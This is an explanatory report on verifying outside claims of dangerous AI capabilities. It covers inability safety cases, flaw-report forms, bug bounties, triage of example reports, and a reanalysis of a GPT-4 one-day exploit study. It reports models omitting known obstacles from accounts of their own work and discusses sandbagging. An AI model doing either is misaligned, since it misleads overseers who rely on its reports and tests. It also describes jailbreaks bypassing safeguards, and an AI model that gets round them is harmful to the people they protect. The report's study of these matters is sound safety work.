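# Verifying outside claims that an AI model has an unexpected dangerous capability

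## Inability arguments and the outside claims that can undo them

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, chiefly the ability to help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. A poor score often becomes part of the argument for releasing the model. Once other people can use the model, some report that it can do what the tests suggested it could not. These people include academics, security researchers who are paid for each flaw they find, rival companies and anonymous users who share screenshots. This report calls such an assertion a claim, and the person or organisation making it the claimant. Someone at the company or an outside evaluator then has to find out whether the claim is true and whether it changes anything.

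A check can lead a developer to dismiss a true claim or accept a false one. If the developer dismisses a true claim, the model stays on sale behind protections meant for a weaker one, and everyone who read the claim knows what to try. The mistake can also carry over to later models. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) points out that, under Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one model staying below an alert threshold is grounds to assume that any model built before the next round of testing will also stay below it. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, nobody can recall the copies.

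If the developer instead believes a false claim, engineers spend weeks on a problem that does not exist, and tighter filters block legitimate work, including finding and fixing security flaws. Withdrawing the model cuts off every customer at once. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the launch page for two of the company's models, includes an apology to customers for such a suspension. This error shows up quickly and costs revenue, while a wrongly dismissed claim may do no visible damage for months. A developer therefore always has a reason to find claims unconvincing, and whoever checks them should bear that in mind.

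### How an inability argument works

Whether an outside claim undermines a developer's safety case depends on what the developer argued. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated setting. The practice comes from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) notes its growing role in the safety policies of leading AI developers. Few developers set out the whole argument, so readers more often have to piece it together from the system card, the document of test results that accompanies a new model.

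An inability argument is the claim, within a safety case, that the model lacks the capability to cause a given harm even with every safeguard removed. Safeguards are measures that keep users from reaching a capability the model has, such as training it to refuse or using a classifier to block requests. Control and trustworthiness arguments are instead based on the premise that the model has the capability. A control argument relies on the safeguards, while a trustworthiness argument relies on the model's consistent good behaviour.

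*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), a joint work of the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, shows in detail how an inability argument is built. It starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it down until it reaches claims that a test can settle.

They first divide attacks into conventional and novel ones. Nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has thought of, so the developer promises to watch for novel attacks after release, revise the safety case when one turns up, and take the model offline if necessary. Reports from outside are therefore part of the argument from the beginning.

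For conventional attacks, the next step is to define a risk model, which consists of an attacker, a method and a target. In the running example, a technically minded person with no security expertise uses the AI model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. Developers don't need to cover every combination, but they test at least the "easiest" risk models, where the least sophisticated capability would be enough to cause harm. They reason that an AI model that doesn't help with these is unlikely to help much with harder ones.

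Developers cannot let a novice attack a real power station as a test, so evaluators use proxy tasks. In the template, these are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. One set covers finding flaws and another covers exploiting them. The threshold for each set is the performance of a "cybersecurity apprentice", one tier above the non-expert. Placing that threshold properly requires measuring how far non-experts and apprentices get with internet search alone, without the model.

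Evaluators then choose the evaluation setting. They can let the model work by itself, let it work with hints from a human overseer, or run an uplift experiment, which measures how much further a person gets with the model than with the other tools available to them. The two automated settings matter because a skilled attacker would put the model in a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts, rather than type questions into a chat window. The resulting agent might be more capable than the attacker using a chat window.

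The argument is that the model did not score above the apprentice baseline on the exercises, so it cannot raise a non-expert to the level of an apprentice, and this risk model is therefore no cause for concern. The argument treats the other risk models the same way. Each inference needs an extra assumption, such as that the exercises resemble real attacks or that the list of risk models is complete.

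One assumption concerns elicitation, the effort made to get a model to show its full capability. Modest effort may be enough if the imagined attacker is unskilled. For a sophisticated attacker, Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to refine prompts, add tools such as a web browser, build scaffolds and train the model further on examples of the task. Evaluators should repeat these steps until the model no longer fails for reasons unrelated to its ability and more work brings little improvement.

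### Where an outside finding can strike

A defeater is a reason or finding that, if true, breaks a step in a safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies a method called Assurance 2.0 to the cyber template. Under this method, a defeater that survives investigation leaves its step either false or unsupported. Once a step is unsupported, so is everything above it, including the conclusion that the model is safe. An inconclusive investigation has the same effect, because the step stays unsupported until someone refutes the defeater. A developer that receives many outside claims could not apply so strict a rule to every screenshot, but the rule makes sense for claims that give a specific reason to doubt a specific step.

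They took a small fragment of the cyber argument with seven components, all of which must hold. If the components are independent and each holds with probability p, the fragment holds with probability p⁷, so 95% confidence in the fragment requires p to be about 99.3%. If an outside finding then cuts confidence in one component to 60%, confidence in the fragment drops to 0.6 × 0.993⁶, or about 58%. Nobody can really measure such probabilities to a tenth of a percent, and the authors doubt that developers could reach such high confidence, but one good finding is still enough to undo the argument, however well the developer supported the other components.

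The list of risk models may be incomplete. The 2024 template covers human attackers who use AI but excludes AI systems that attack on their own initiative, because such capabilities were "speculative" at the time. A claim that a model had broken into a system unasked would not contradict any of the template's tests, because they don't cover that case.

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro had a different kind of flaw. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend) because this would take both situational awareness and stealth at the level of the best humans. The DeepMind reviewers countered with two accidents that involved no stealth, only access to a sensitive system and a failure of ordinary checks. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines.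 In 2012, a software deployment error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. The reviewers did not need to run the model to find this flaw, so a claimant without a demonstration may still have a defeater.

The proxy tasks may be the wrong ones, for example because they are too hard. Failure at a very hard task is weak evidence of inability, because real harm may require much less, whereas failure at an easy task is good evidence. The defeater checklist by Barrett, Fox and colleagues lists this problem under confirmation bias, with an example in which the developer notices that its chosen proxy task is particularly difficult and replaces it with an easier one. An easy task can mislead when a claimant shows the model succeeding at it and infers that the model could manage a real attack. An easy task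 can also be irrelevant if it leaves out the skills at which the model is strong. Goemans and colleagues note that commercial pressure gives evaluators an incentive to pick tasks on which the model does badly.

Weak elicitation is probably the flaw in an inability argument that outsiders are best placed to find. There are many of them, they have months rather than weeks, and they will try scaffolds that did not exist when the evaluators stopped work. Some will not publish what they learn. A government may have a private collection of software flaws to train a model on, which no company evaluator can match. Under the checklist's entry on overconfidence, the developer should check whether similar evaluation methods have been shown to miss a capability, and lower its confidence if they have. The template's remedy is to set the threshold low enough that a moderate improvement after release still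 leaves the model on the safe side of it.

Elicitation might also fail, less ordinarily, because a model sandbags, meaning that it deliberately does badly on a test. In 2024 this worry was hypothetical, and the template treats current models as very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. The worry has since become harder to dismiss. In a November 2026 system card, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing it was being evaluated (reviewed point by point in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). A model that knows it is being tested won't necessarily sandbag, but it needs that knowledge to do badly on purpose.

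An outside claim can also challenge the threshold. One error on the checklist is equivocation, as when a safety case uses "uplift" in a stricter sense near the top of the argument than lower down. This could easily happen in the cyber template, because its objective concerns unacceptable risk while its tests measure only whether a non-expert rises to the next tier of skill. The tests would miss a non-expert who stays at the same tier but attacks ten times as many targets, and the authors list larger and more frequent attacks among the things their framework does not yet capture. A claimant who shows this kind of gain has found real uplift, even though every score in the developer's tables is correct.

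Outsiders find problems that developers miss, and Barrett, Fox and colleagues attribute this largely to motivated reasoning. A team whose task is to show that a system is safe will tend to read its evidence that way. They cite an external review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of inadvertent launch. Someone involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers' not expecting the system to be safe. However, such scrutiny is slow compared with how quickly claims arrive on social media. The DeepMind review took six people about a day a week for three months to complete one round of comment on one published case.

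### Four kinds of claim

A headline that an AI model "can hack" could mean any of four things, which are relevant to different parts of a safety case.

| What the claimant asserts | Part of the safety case at risk | Still open if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a dangerous capability | The inability argument | Whether ordinary users can reach it through the safeguards |
| Its safeguards can be bypassed | The control argument | Whether anything dangerous lies behind them |
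| It behaved dangerously unprompted | The trustworthiness argument, and any list of risk models with only human attackers in it | Whether it would do so in normal use, and how much damage it could do |
| Someone has used it to do harm | The judgement that the overall risk is acceptable, and the plans for monitoring and response | Whether the attacker needed the model |

People most often confuse claims of a jailbreak with claims of a capability. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a successful one does not by itself show that the model has a dangerous capability. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic responded to one of the reports about Claude Fable 5 by saying that weaker models could do the same things. The reverse also occurs, when someone demonstrates a capability on a version of the model that the public cannot use.

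A finding about safeguards can be serious without affecting the inability argument. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, describes one in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio had early access to several variants of the model from 26 October. In one variant, OpenAI had switched off the separate classifiers that screen requests, leaving only the model's own training as a safeguard. That variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening, although earlier models had refused in the same condition. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout. These results did not change anyone's estimate of what the model could do in biology.

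Not every safety-case scheme separates inability from refusal. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) groups refusal training with the claim that a system cannot cause serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it, and classes both as "intrinsic" arguments. A developer who follows that scheme may write "the model cannot" where the evidence supports only "the model declines to". A jailbreak then defeats what looks like an inability argument. When an outside claim arrives, it helps to check whether the developer's tests measured inability or refusal.

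Dangerous behaviour that nobody asked for is a matter of disposition, and it can be undramatic. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI, in its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling Sol, found both models more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This tendency is unrelated to any capability threshold, but it weakens any argument that relies on the model's own account of what it did.

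The OECD's AI incident monitor distinguishes hazards, where a system could cause harm, from incidents, where harm has occurred. Its entry on GPT-6 Astra, *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), lists no reported harm from that model's deployment. The entry also mentions recent cyberattacks involving earlier OpenAI tools, which a hurried reader could easily attribute to Astra. Even when an attack is confirmed, the attacker might have succeeded without the model. The absence of reported harm doesn't show that a model lacks a capability either, because attackers have good reason to hide their methods.

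A single report often contains more than one kind of claim. If someone reports that a jailbroken model produced a working attack on a well-defended system, the developer has to examine both the bypass and the capability, since either may be real without the other.

### When the developer already concedes the capability

The 2024 template was written when a developer could plausibly argue that its best model was of little use to an attacker. Developers say the opposite about many of the frontier models of 2026. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, by which the company means that the model, suitably equipped, can find unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems without human direction. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, both released in November, are at the same level. OpenAI's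 *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model, also introduced that month, that the company trained specifically to find exploitable flaws, so an inability argument in cybersecurity would make no sense for it.

The safety cases for such models have to rest mainly on safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, bars deployment of a model at the "High" level until the company has sufficiently minimised the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. Anthropic showed this dependence on safeguards unusually clearly when it released one model in two forms. According to the system card, the general public got Fable 5, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while a small number of trusted partners got Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted. The same card, as quoted in SC Media's *Mythos-level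 Fable model released to public*, calls breaking the cyber safeguards "extremely difficult" though not impossible, and this is now the statement an outside claimant would need to dispute.

Some older defeaters lose their force in the process. OpenAI would learn nothing new from proof that GPT-6.2 Astra can discover an unknown software flaw, because it has already published that finding. Proof that an anonymous user can get the model to do so against someone else's system would still have force. Companies that build products on such models may need a control argument of their own. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of a fictional robotics company adopting an AI coding agent, and concludes that customers would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model on which to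 build that argument. Frontier developers do not currently give customers such a safety case, so a customer who hears an outside claim has little to check it against.

Inability arguments still support some narrower claims. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical for cybersecurity but below High for the ability to improve AI systems, and it rates both November models High, not Critical, for biological and chemical risk. These lower ratings are in effect statements about what the models cannot do. Mowshowitz doubts that the models deserve the Critical rating in biology, but is "not so confident that they don't". Smaller and cheaper models depend more heavily on such statements, which go out of date with each release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every test on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated corporate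 network with strong defences, while GPT-6.2 Astra completed all twelve. A claim about "OpenAI's model" that does not name the version could therefore be old news or a serious defeater to an inability argument, depending on which of the two models the claimant used.

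## Receiving and sorting reports

Whoever receives a claim usually has to start by asking for missing details, often including the model's version. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and found that most have a field for the model's name and a free-text box for anything else. Developers told them this is too little to act on. Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product.

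### Where claims come from

Academic papers tend to give the fullest account of method, but the developer may have replaced the model by the time a paper is published. People who use an online service also often cannot see which version they are getting. Academics who worry about misuse may withhold their prompts, the information the developer needs most.

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each flaw they report, bring in better instructions for reproducing the flaw because the rules require them. Their coverage is limited because people look for whatever the bounty pays for.

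Contracted red-teamers, specialists whom a developer hires to attack its own model, get access that outsiders lack, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. However, the developer chooses these testers and may limit what they publish. Independent red-teamers can publish freely but have access only to the public product, so they may struggle to tell whether the model was unable to do a task or a safeguard blocked it.

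Social media posts arrive fastest but leave out most of what a verifier needs, including the model version, the prompt, the number of attempts and often the poster's name. Developers are partly to blame for reports being made this way. Longpre and colleagues met many researchers who did not know that official channels existed, and note that companies often run two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes the result as a choice between a discreet email that disappears and a public shaming.

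A government may know of misuse that nobody else can see but be unwilling to show its evidence. When the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Rival companies have skilled evaluators and plenty of computing power, but they also have an obvious interest in the outcome. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models plausibly have the same flaw. Bounty companies have a commercial interest too. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*, about Fable 5, also advertises the company's own bounty programme.

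### The flaw report form

In 2025 Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed a standard form for such reports, legal protection for the people who file them, and a shared centre to pass them on. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises the proposal. The term "flaw" is deliberately broad and covers any conditions or behaviour that let someone violate a policy, written or unwritten, on safety, security or other unwanted effects.

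The form asks which system the claimant tested, so that the receiver can test the same one. Timestamps let a developer work out which version and classifiers were running then. If the developer keeps logs, it may also find the whole session, including attempts that the claimant did not mention. FLARE-AI, the 2026 successor to the form, has an optional session identifier for this purpose.

The receiver uses the description of the flaw to identify which part of the safety case it could undermine. Steps to reproduce the flaw let someone else check it without having to design a test from scratch.

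The claimant also fills in a field naming the policy that the flaw violates, which helps the receiver send the report to the right team. This field suits jailbreaks better than capabilities, because a model that finds a software flaw for a permitted user has broken no usage rule. The model's behavior may still contradict a sentence in its system card, and the receiver should ask the claimant for that sentence. FLARE-AI renamed the field "potential policy violations" because the earlier label made reporters sound as if they were confessing to something.

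Tags for the affected model and the type of impact help the receiver prioritize reports and find related ones. They could also let other organizations subscribe to relevant reports. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives the examples of Meta subscribing to every report tagged "Llama 3.3" and government agencies subscribing to every report tagged with a cybersecurity impact.

For flaws in what a model writes, Longpre and Appel recommend that reports also state how often the unwanted output appears across relevant prompts. The lower this rate, the more attempts a fair test needs. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one success needs the smallest n for which 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 0.95. That is 5 attempts if p is 50% and 149 if p is 2%. A tester who did not know the rate and stopped after 20 attempts would miss the 2% flaw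 about two times in three.

Reporters want a shorter form than receivers do. After consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues settled on six required fields and up to 30 in all for their form, FLARE-AI. It opens with yes/no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. Another yes/no question covers child sexual abuse material, and a yes stops the submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because merely possessing the evidence can be a crime. The form also has a field for whether the reporter has gone public or plans to. Receivers called this critical for deciding what to handle first, but of the twelve existing systems, only Google's and the one run by the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University include it.

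A developer that expects capability claims should ask reporters what scaffold they used and whether a human gave the model any hints, because a result that depended on an expert's steering is a different finding from one the model reached by itself.

### Legal protection and a shared centre

Many providers' terms of service forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and either phrase, read broadly, covers ordinary testing. Longpre and Appel argue that this deters researchers, so some never report what they find and others tell only one of the companies affected. They ask developers for a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action unless evidence shows that the researcher broke published rules of engagement. The wider proposal would also protect testers from losing their accounts.

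A proposed Disclosure Coordination Center would take in reports and forward them to everyone who could act on them, including model developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. The public would learn of each flaw after a delay, and the center would set the delay for sensitive cases. The argument for such a center is that a trick that works on one company's model often works on another's.

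Anthropic's bounty policy of May 2026 already offers a safe harbour, but Anthropic decides "in our sole determination" who qualifies. The policy focuses on flaws in infrastructure and code, so someone testing whether Claude could help to make a pathogen cannot be sure of protection. HackerOne, the platform that hosts the policy, describes a stronger safe harbour in its *Bug Bounty Maturity Framework*, one that defines good-faith research and explicitly waives any conflicting terms of service.

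Developers reasonably worry about such promises because, in the logs, a researcher probing for weapons knowledge looks much like a person who wants it. One solution is to have testers identify themselves. Anthropic, for example, requires its bounty hunters to use a HackerOne email address and label their requests with their username. Requiring identification conflicts with another of Longpre and Appel's recommendations, to let people report anonymously. Only three of the twelve systems in the 2026 survey allow this.

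Longpre, Zhu and colleagues raise several objections to their own scheme. A central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, so FLARE-AI stores no reports and lets each reporter choose the recipients. A coordination centre that sets publication dates could hardly work without receiving and storing reports, and a report of a jailbreak that yields weapons information is itself dangerous. Small developers may struggle to process machine-readable reports, and people will disagree about what counts as a flaw. Nobody has yet measured whether the form increases reporting or speeds up repairs. The case for the form still seems strong, because a developer can adopt it without waiting for the centre.

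### What the bounties pay for

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all exclude most jailbreaks from their general bounties. OpenAI's safety bounty covers agents hijacked with planted text, leaks of proprietary information and ways around account restrictions (*Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program*, 2026). Anthropic's main bounty pays for flaws in its systems and code, and the company asks people to email jailbreaks and other safety problems separately. Google opened a dedicated AI programme in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues as out of scope, but Longpre and colleagues count three of Google's four categories of prompt attack as in scope. Both accounts are consistent with Google's *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, which directs concerns about harmful content to another channel.

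OpenAI and Anthropic run separate, narrower programmes for jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer five biological safety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI has since made this a standing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward to $50,000. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 in 2025 for universal jailbreaks, which work consistently across many topics, and later accepted jailbreaks that people had found on social media. After the reports about Fable 5, Anthropic added a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks in that model and drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale.

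Among the general programmes, OpenAI's safety bounty pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek. Google's top base reward is $20,000, which multipliers can raise to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

OpenAI accepts a report of a hijacked agent only if the attack works at least half the time. Anthropic sets no percentage but requires a working proof of concept and steps detailed enough to repeat. OpenAI's threshold makes sense for deciding which product bugs to pay for, but it would be a poor test of a dangerous capability. It would exclude an attack that works one time in ten, even though an attacker who could make 22 independent attempts would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

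Claimants also give up some freedom to publish. Anthropic says it supports public disclosure, but asks researchers not to reveal even that a vulnerability exists until it gives written permission. They may still report similar problems to other companies. OpenAI's biological bounty puts all findings under a non-disclosure agreement. Google's programme has a route to public disclosure, according to the 2026 survey. HackerOne says researchers may typically publish responsibly after 90 days. Because of these terms, a lack of published jailbreaks is weak evidence that the companies have received few.

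None of the three companies appears to offer a standing reward for showing that a model has an unexpected capability when no safeguard was bypassed. OpenAI comes closest, with a safety bounty that accepts cases where one of its agents takes a "potentially harmful action" not otherwise listed in the rules, if the harm is plausible and material. It may also pay for other flaws case by case, but these need "discrete remediation steps", and a capability cannot be patched. Anthropic would presumably accept such a finding at its email address for safety issues, but it states no reward. An older rule in Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excluded harmful uses that other tools already allow, and gave the example of finding a vulnerability in open-source software. FLARE-AI accepts capability findings as hazards but pays nothing. People who find a flaw in an inability argument therefore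 have more reason to write a paper or a post than to file a report.

### When machines write the reports

A developer that opens its reporting channels to more people should expect the same trouble with AI-written reports that software projects have had. The best figures come from curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, which had run a bug bounty since 2019. In *Death by a thousand slops*, its lead developer, Stenberg (2025), counted about two security reports a week. About a fifth were AI slop, and by early July only about 5% of the year's reports had proved to be genuine vulnerabilities.

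According to LWN, Stenberg tried several filters. He asked reporters whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports until people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports and moved them to GitHub. Stenberg (2026) soon wrote in *curl security moves again* that moving to GitHub was a mistake, and on 1 March the project returned to HackerOne, still without rewards.

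The reports then became better and more frequent. By May, curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg, quoted in Willison (2026), thought their quality was higher than ever. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* gives the confirmed share that spring as 15–16%. The team received seven reports in one April week and confirmed one, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of 11 April 2026. At the 2026 rates, curl could expect about one genuine vulnerability a week, compared with about one every ten weeks at the 2025 rates. Ending the rewards may have driven off some of the worst reporters, but AI tools improved over the same months, so it is hard to say how much ending them mattered.

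Better reports did not make the work manageable. Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to file low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, where others can help assess them. In *Scrutinize our assessments* and the posts around it, Stenberg calls this a survival strategy and accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit minor flaws.

Other projects have also cut back. heise online's *Due to AI* reports that the software company Nextcloud suspended payments and that the Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards flaws found in open-source projects, stopped taking submissions. HackerOne explained the Internet Bug Bounty's pause by saying that flaws were being found faster than they could be fixed, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Submissions to Bugcrowd, which hosts OpenAI's bounty, more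 than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and most of them were false or poor, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

Rejecting every report that an AI helped to write would be a mistake. In September, an Anthropic researcher using the company's new scanner reported one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in a long time, with a complete set-up for reproducing it, and the curl team confirmed it within hours. Stenberg says he cares little how someone found a problem. He wants a script that triggers the problem and an opening paragraph in which a human explains it and its consequences in a few sentences. AI developers can ask for the same, except that they should not make someone who claims a model has a dangerous biological capability prove it by producing something dangerous.

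### A first sorting

Before anyone runs a test, four questions settle who should handle a report and how soon:

- Is it about a capability, a bypass, unprompted behaviour or actual misuse?
- How bad would it be if it were true?
- Can someone test it now?
- Is harm already under way?

The receiver should judge severity as if the claim were true and assess the claimant's credibility later. In software, the claimant's severity rating is a fair upper limit. Stenberg says that researchers almost never understate a problem, and that the curl team could quickly rate over 90% of recent submissions below high severity. Treating the claimant's rating as an upper limit is riskier for AI, because an ordinary user who stumbles on something in a chatbot may not know how serious it is.

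GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, the software company's handbook for its own bug bounty, tells staff to take the most severe new reports first, from any queue, then close duplicates and invalid reports, then work through the rest from the oldest. This order would also suit an AI developer. The sample deadlines in HackerOne's framework would suit it less well, because the three business days allowed for assessing a critical report start only when the company has enough information to reproduce the problem. A report of a serious danger could therefore wait indefinitely if it left out a prompt.

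Consider three invented reports about a model called M, whose system card says that it cannot break into a well-defended server.

**Report A.** A doctoral student emails the developer and says that M took over a well-defended test server in 6 of 20 runs and never refused. She had given M a terminal and a script that let it retry. She names the version she tested and attaches the logs and a copy of the server.

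**Report B.** An anonymous account posts a cropped screenshot in which M seems to explain how to make a virus spread more easily. The poster says a secret prompt produced the answer.

**Report C.** A hospital's IT contractor writes to customer support to say that an intruder's program on one of the hospital's machines is still calling M every few seconds.

| | Report A | Report B | Report C |
|---|---|---|---|
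| Kind of claim | Capability | Bypass, and perhaps capability | Actual misuse |
| If true | The inability argument fails | Possibly catastrophic | Patients at risk |
| Testable now? | Yes | No, the prompt is missing | Yes, from account records |
| Harm under way? | No sign of it | Unknown | Yes |

The developer handles Report C first, although it contains the least information about what M can do. The developer suspends the account, preserves the records and contacts the hospital. It can wait a few days before investigating whether the intruder needed M.

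Report A goes to the capability evaluators that week. The safeguards team has little to do with it, since the report doesn't involve a bypass. The evaluators should rebuild the student's set-up instead of running her files, much as GitLab tells its staff to write their own version of a reporter's exploit in case the original is malicious.

Report B is the easiest to neglect. Someone should ask the poster privately for the prompt, search the logs for the text in the screenshot, and have a biologist judge whether the visible part would help anyone. If these steps don't settle the claim, the developer should record it as untested rather than false, because someone else may supply the prompt months later. When GitLab learns from a new report that it wrongly closed an earlier one, it reopens the original and pays the second reporter for drawing attention to it.

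## Establishing what was shown: the 2024 one-day vulnerability study

Evaluators have to work out exactly what a claimant did before they try to repeat the result. A paper from April 2024 is a good one to practice on because its headline figure spread widely and a critic challenged it in detail within ten days. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) reported that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 could exploit 87% of the real software flaws they gave it.

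A one-day vulnerability is a publicly known flaw that the owner of the target system has not yet patched. Most have an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) database, a public catalogue that gives each flaw a number and a short description. An attacker who reads the entry knows roughly where to look but often still has to work out how to exploit the flaw.

### What the researchers did

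The four researchers, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, collected 15 flaws. Fourteen came from the CVE database. The other was ACIDRain, a database attack that hackers had once used in some form against a cryptocurrency exchange, causing $50 million in damage. All the software was open source because the researchers needed to rebuild the vulnerable versions in a sandbox, and they dropped any flaw they could not reproduce. Most of the flaws were in web applications, and eight were rated high or critical in severity. Two of the 15 shared a CVE number, so the set is slightly less varied than a set of 15 separate flaws would be.

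The scaffold was 91 lines of code. It used ReAct, a common pattern in which the model decides on a step, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. A prompt of 1,056 tokens (words or pieces of words) encouraged the agent to be creative and not to give up. The agent could operate a web browser, type commands in a terminal, search the web, edit files and run code. It could also retrieve the CVE description of the flaw. The Register, which had corresponded with Daniel Kang, one of the researchers, reported that such agents can follow the links in those descriptions.

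The researchers judged by hand whether each attack had worked. They then ran the same test on GPT-3.5 and eight openly available models, and tried two open-source security tools, ZAP and Metasploit. Finally, they ran GPT-4 again without the CVE descriptions.

### Reading the numbers

| Test | Result | Count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the description, at least one success in five attempts | 86.7% | 13 of 15 flaws | 62% to 96% |
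| The same, counting every run | 40% | 30 of 75 runs | – |
| The same as the first row, only flaws published after the training cutoff | 82% | 9 of 11 flaws | 52% to 95% |
| GPT-4 without the description | 7% | 1 of 15 flaws | 1% to 30% |
| Each of the nine other models, with the description | 0% | 0 of 15 flaws | 0% to 20% |

The 87% is a pass@5 figure, meaning that a flaw counted as exploited if any of five runs succeeded. The paper does not state the total number of runs, but it lists the average number of actions the agent took on each flaw. Every average is a multiple of 0.2, which is consistent with five runs per flaw. Five runs on each of 15 flaws would make 75 runs, and 40% of those is 30.

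The two success rates are consistent with each other. If every run had an independent 40% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five runs would be 1 − (1 − 0.4)⁵, or about 92%. At that rate, the agent would exploit about 14 of the 15 flaws, and it exploited 13. With only one run per flaw, it would be expected to exploit about six.

Which rate matters depends on the attacker. An average run cost $3.52, so an attacker who could retry unnoticed would care mostly about pass@5, while one whose first failure would alert the defenders would care about the 40% single-run success rate. The researchers used the 40% rate to calculate the price of a successful attack, dividing $3.52 by 0.4 to get $8.80.

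Fifteen flaws is a small sample. The last column of the table gives the Wilson interval, a standard way of showing how far the true rate might be from the measured one. For x successes in n trials, with p = x/n and z = 1.96, its two limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The range is about 62% to 96% for 13 successes in 15, and about 1% to 30% for one success in 15. These ranges are far apart, so the description clearly made a large difference. The data don't support finer conclusions, such as whether the agent exploits two-thirds of such flaws or nearly all of them.

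Even these wide intervals understate the uncertainty, because the formula assumes a random sample from a larger population of flaws. The researchers included only flaws they could reproduce, and those may well be easier to exploit. The 87% figure therefore doesn't generalize to closed-source software or to vulnerabilities as a whole.

Without descriptions, the agent identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of them, which gives the 7% success rate. The paper also reports that the agent found 55.6% of the flaws published after GPT-4's training data ended. There are 11 such flaws, and no whole number out of 11 gives 55.6%, but five out of nine does. The agent had exploited nine of the 11 when given the descriptions, so the researchers probably divided by the wrong total. This apparent error does not affect the main result, but a reader would find it only by converting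 the percentages back into counts.

The two security tools scored zero partly because they could not be run on several of the flaws, such as those in Python packages. The researchers had no access to GPT-4's strongest rivals at the time, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the study shows that GPT-4 beat nine weaker models but not whether it was unique.

### The critic's case

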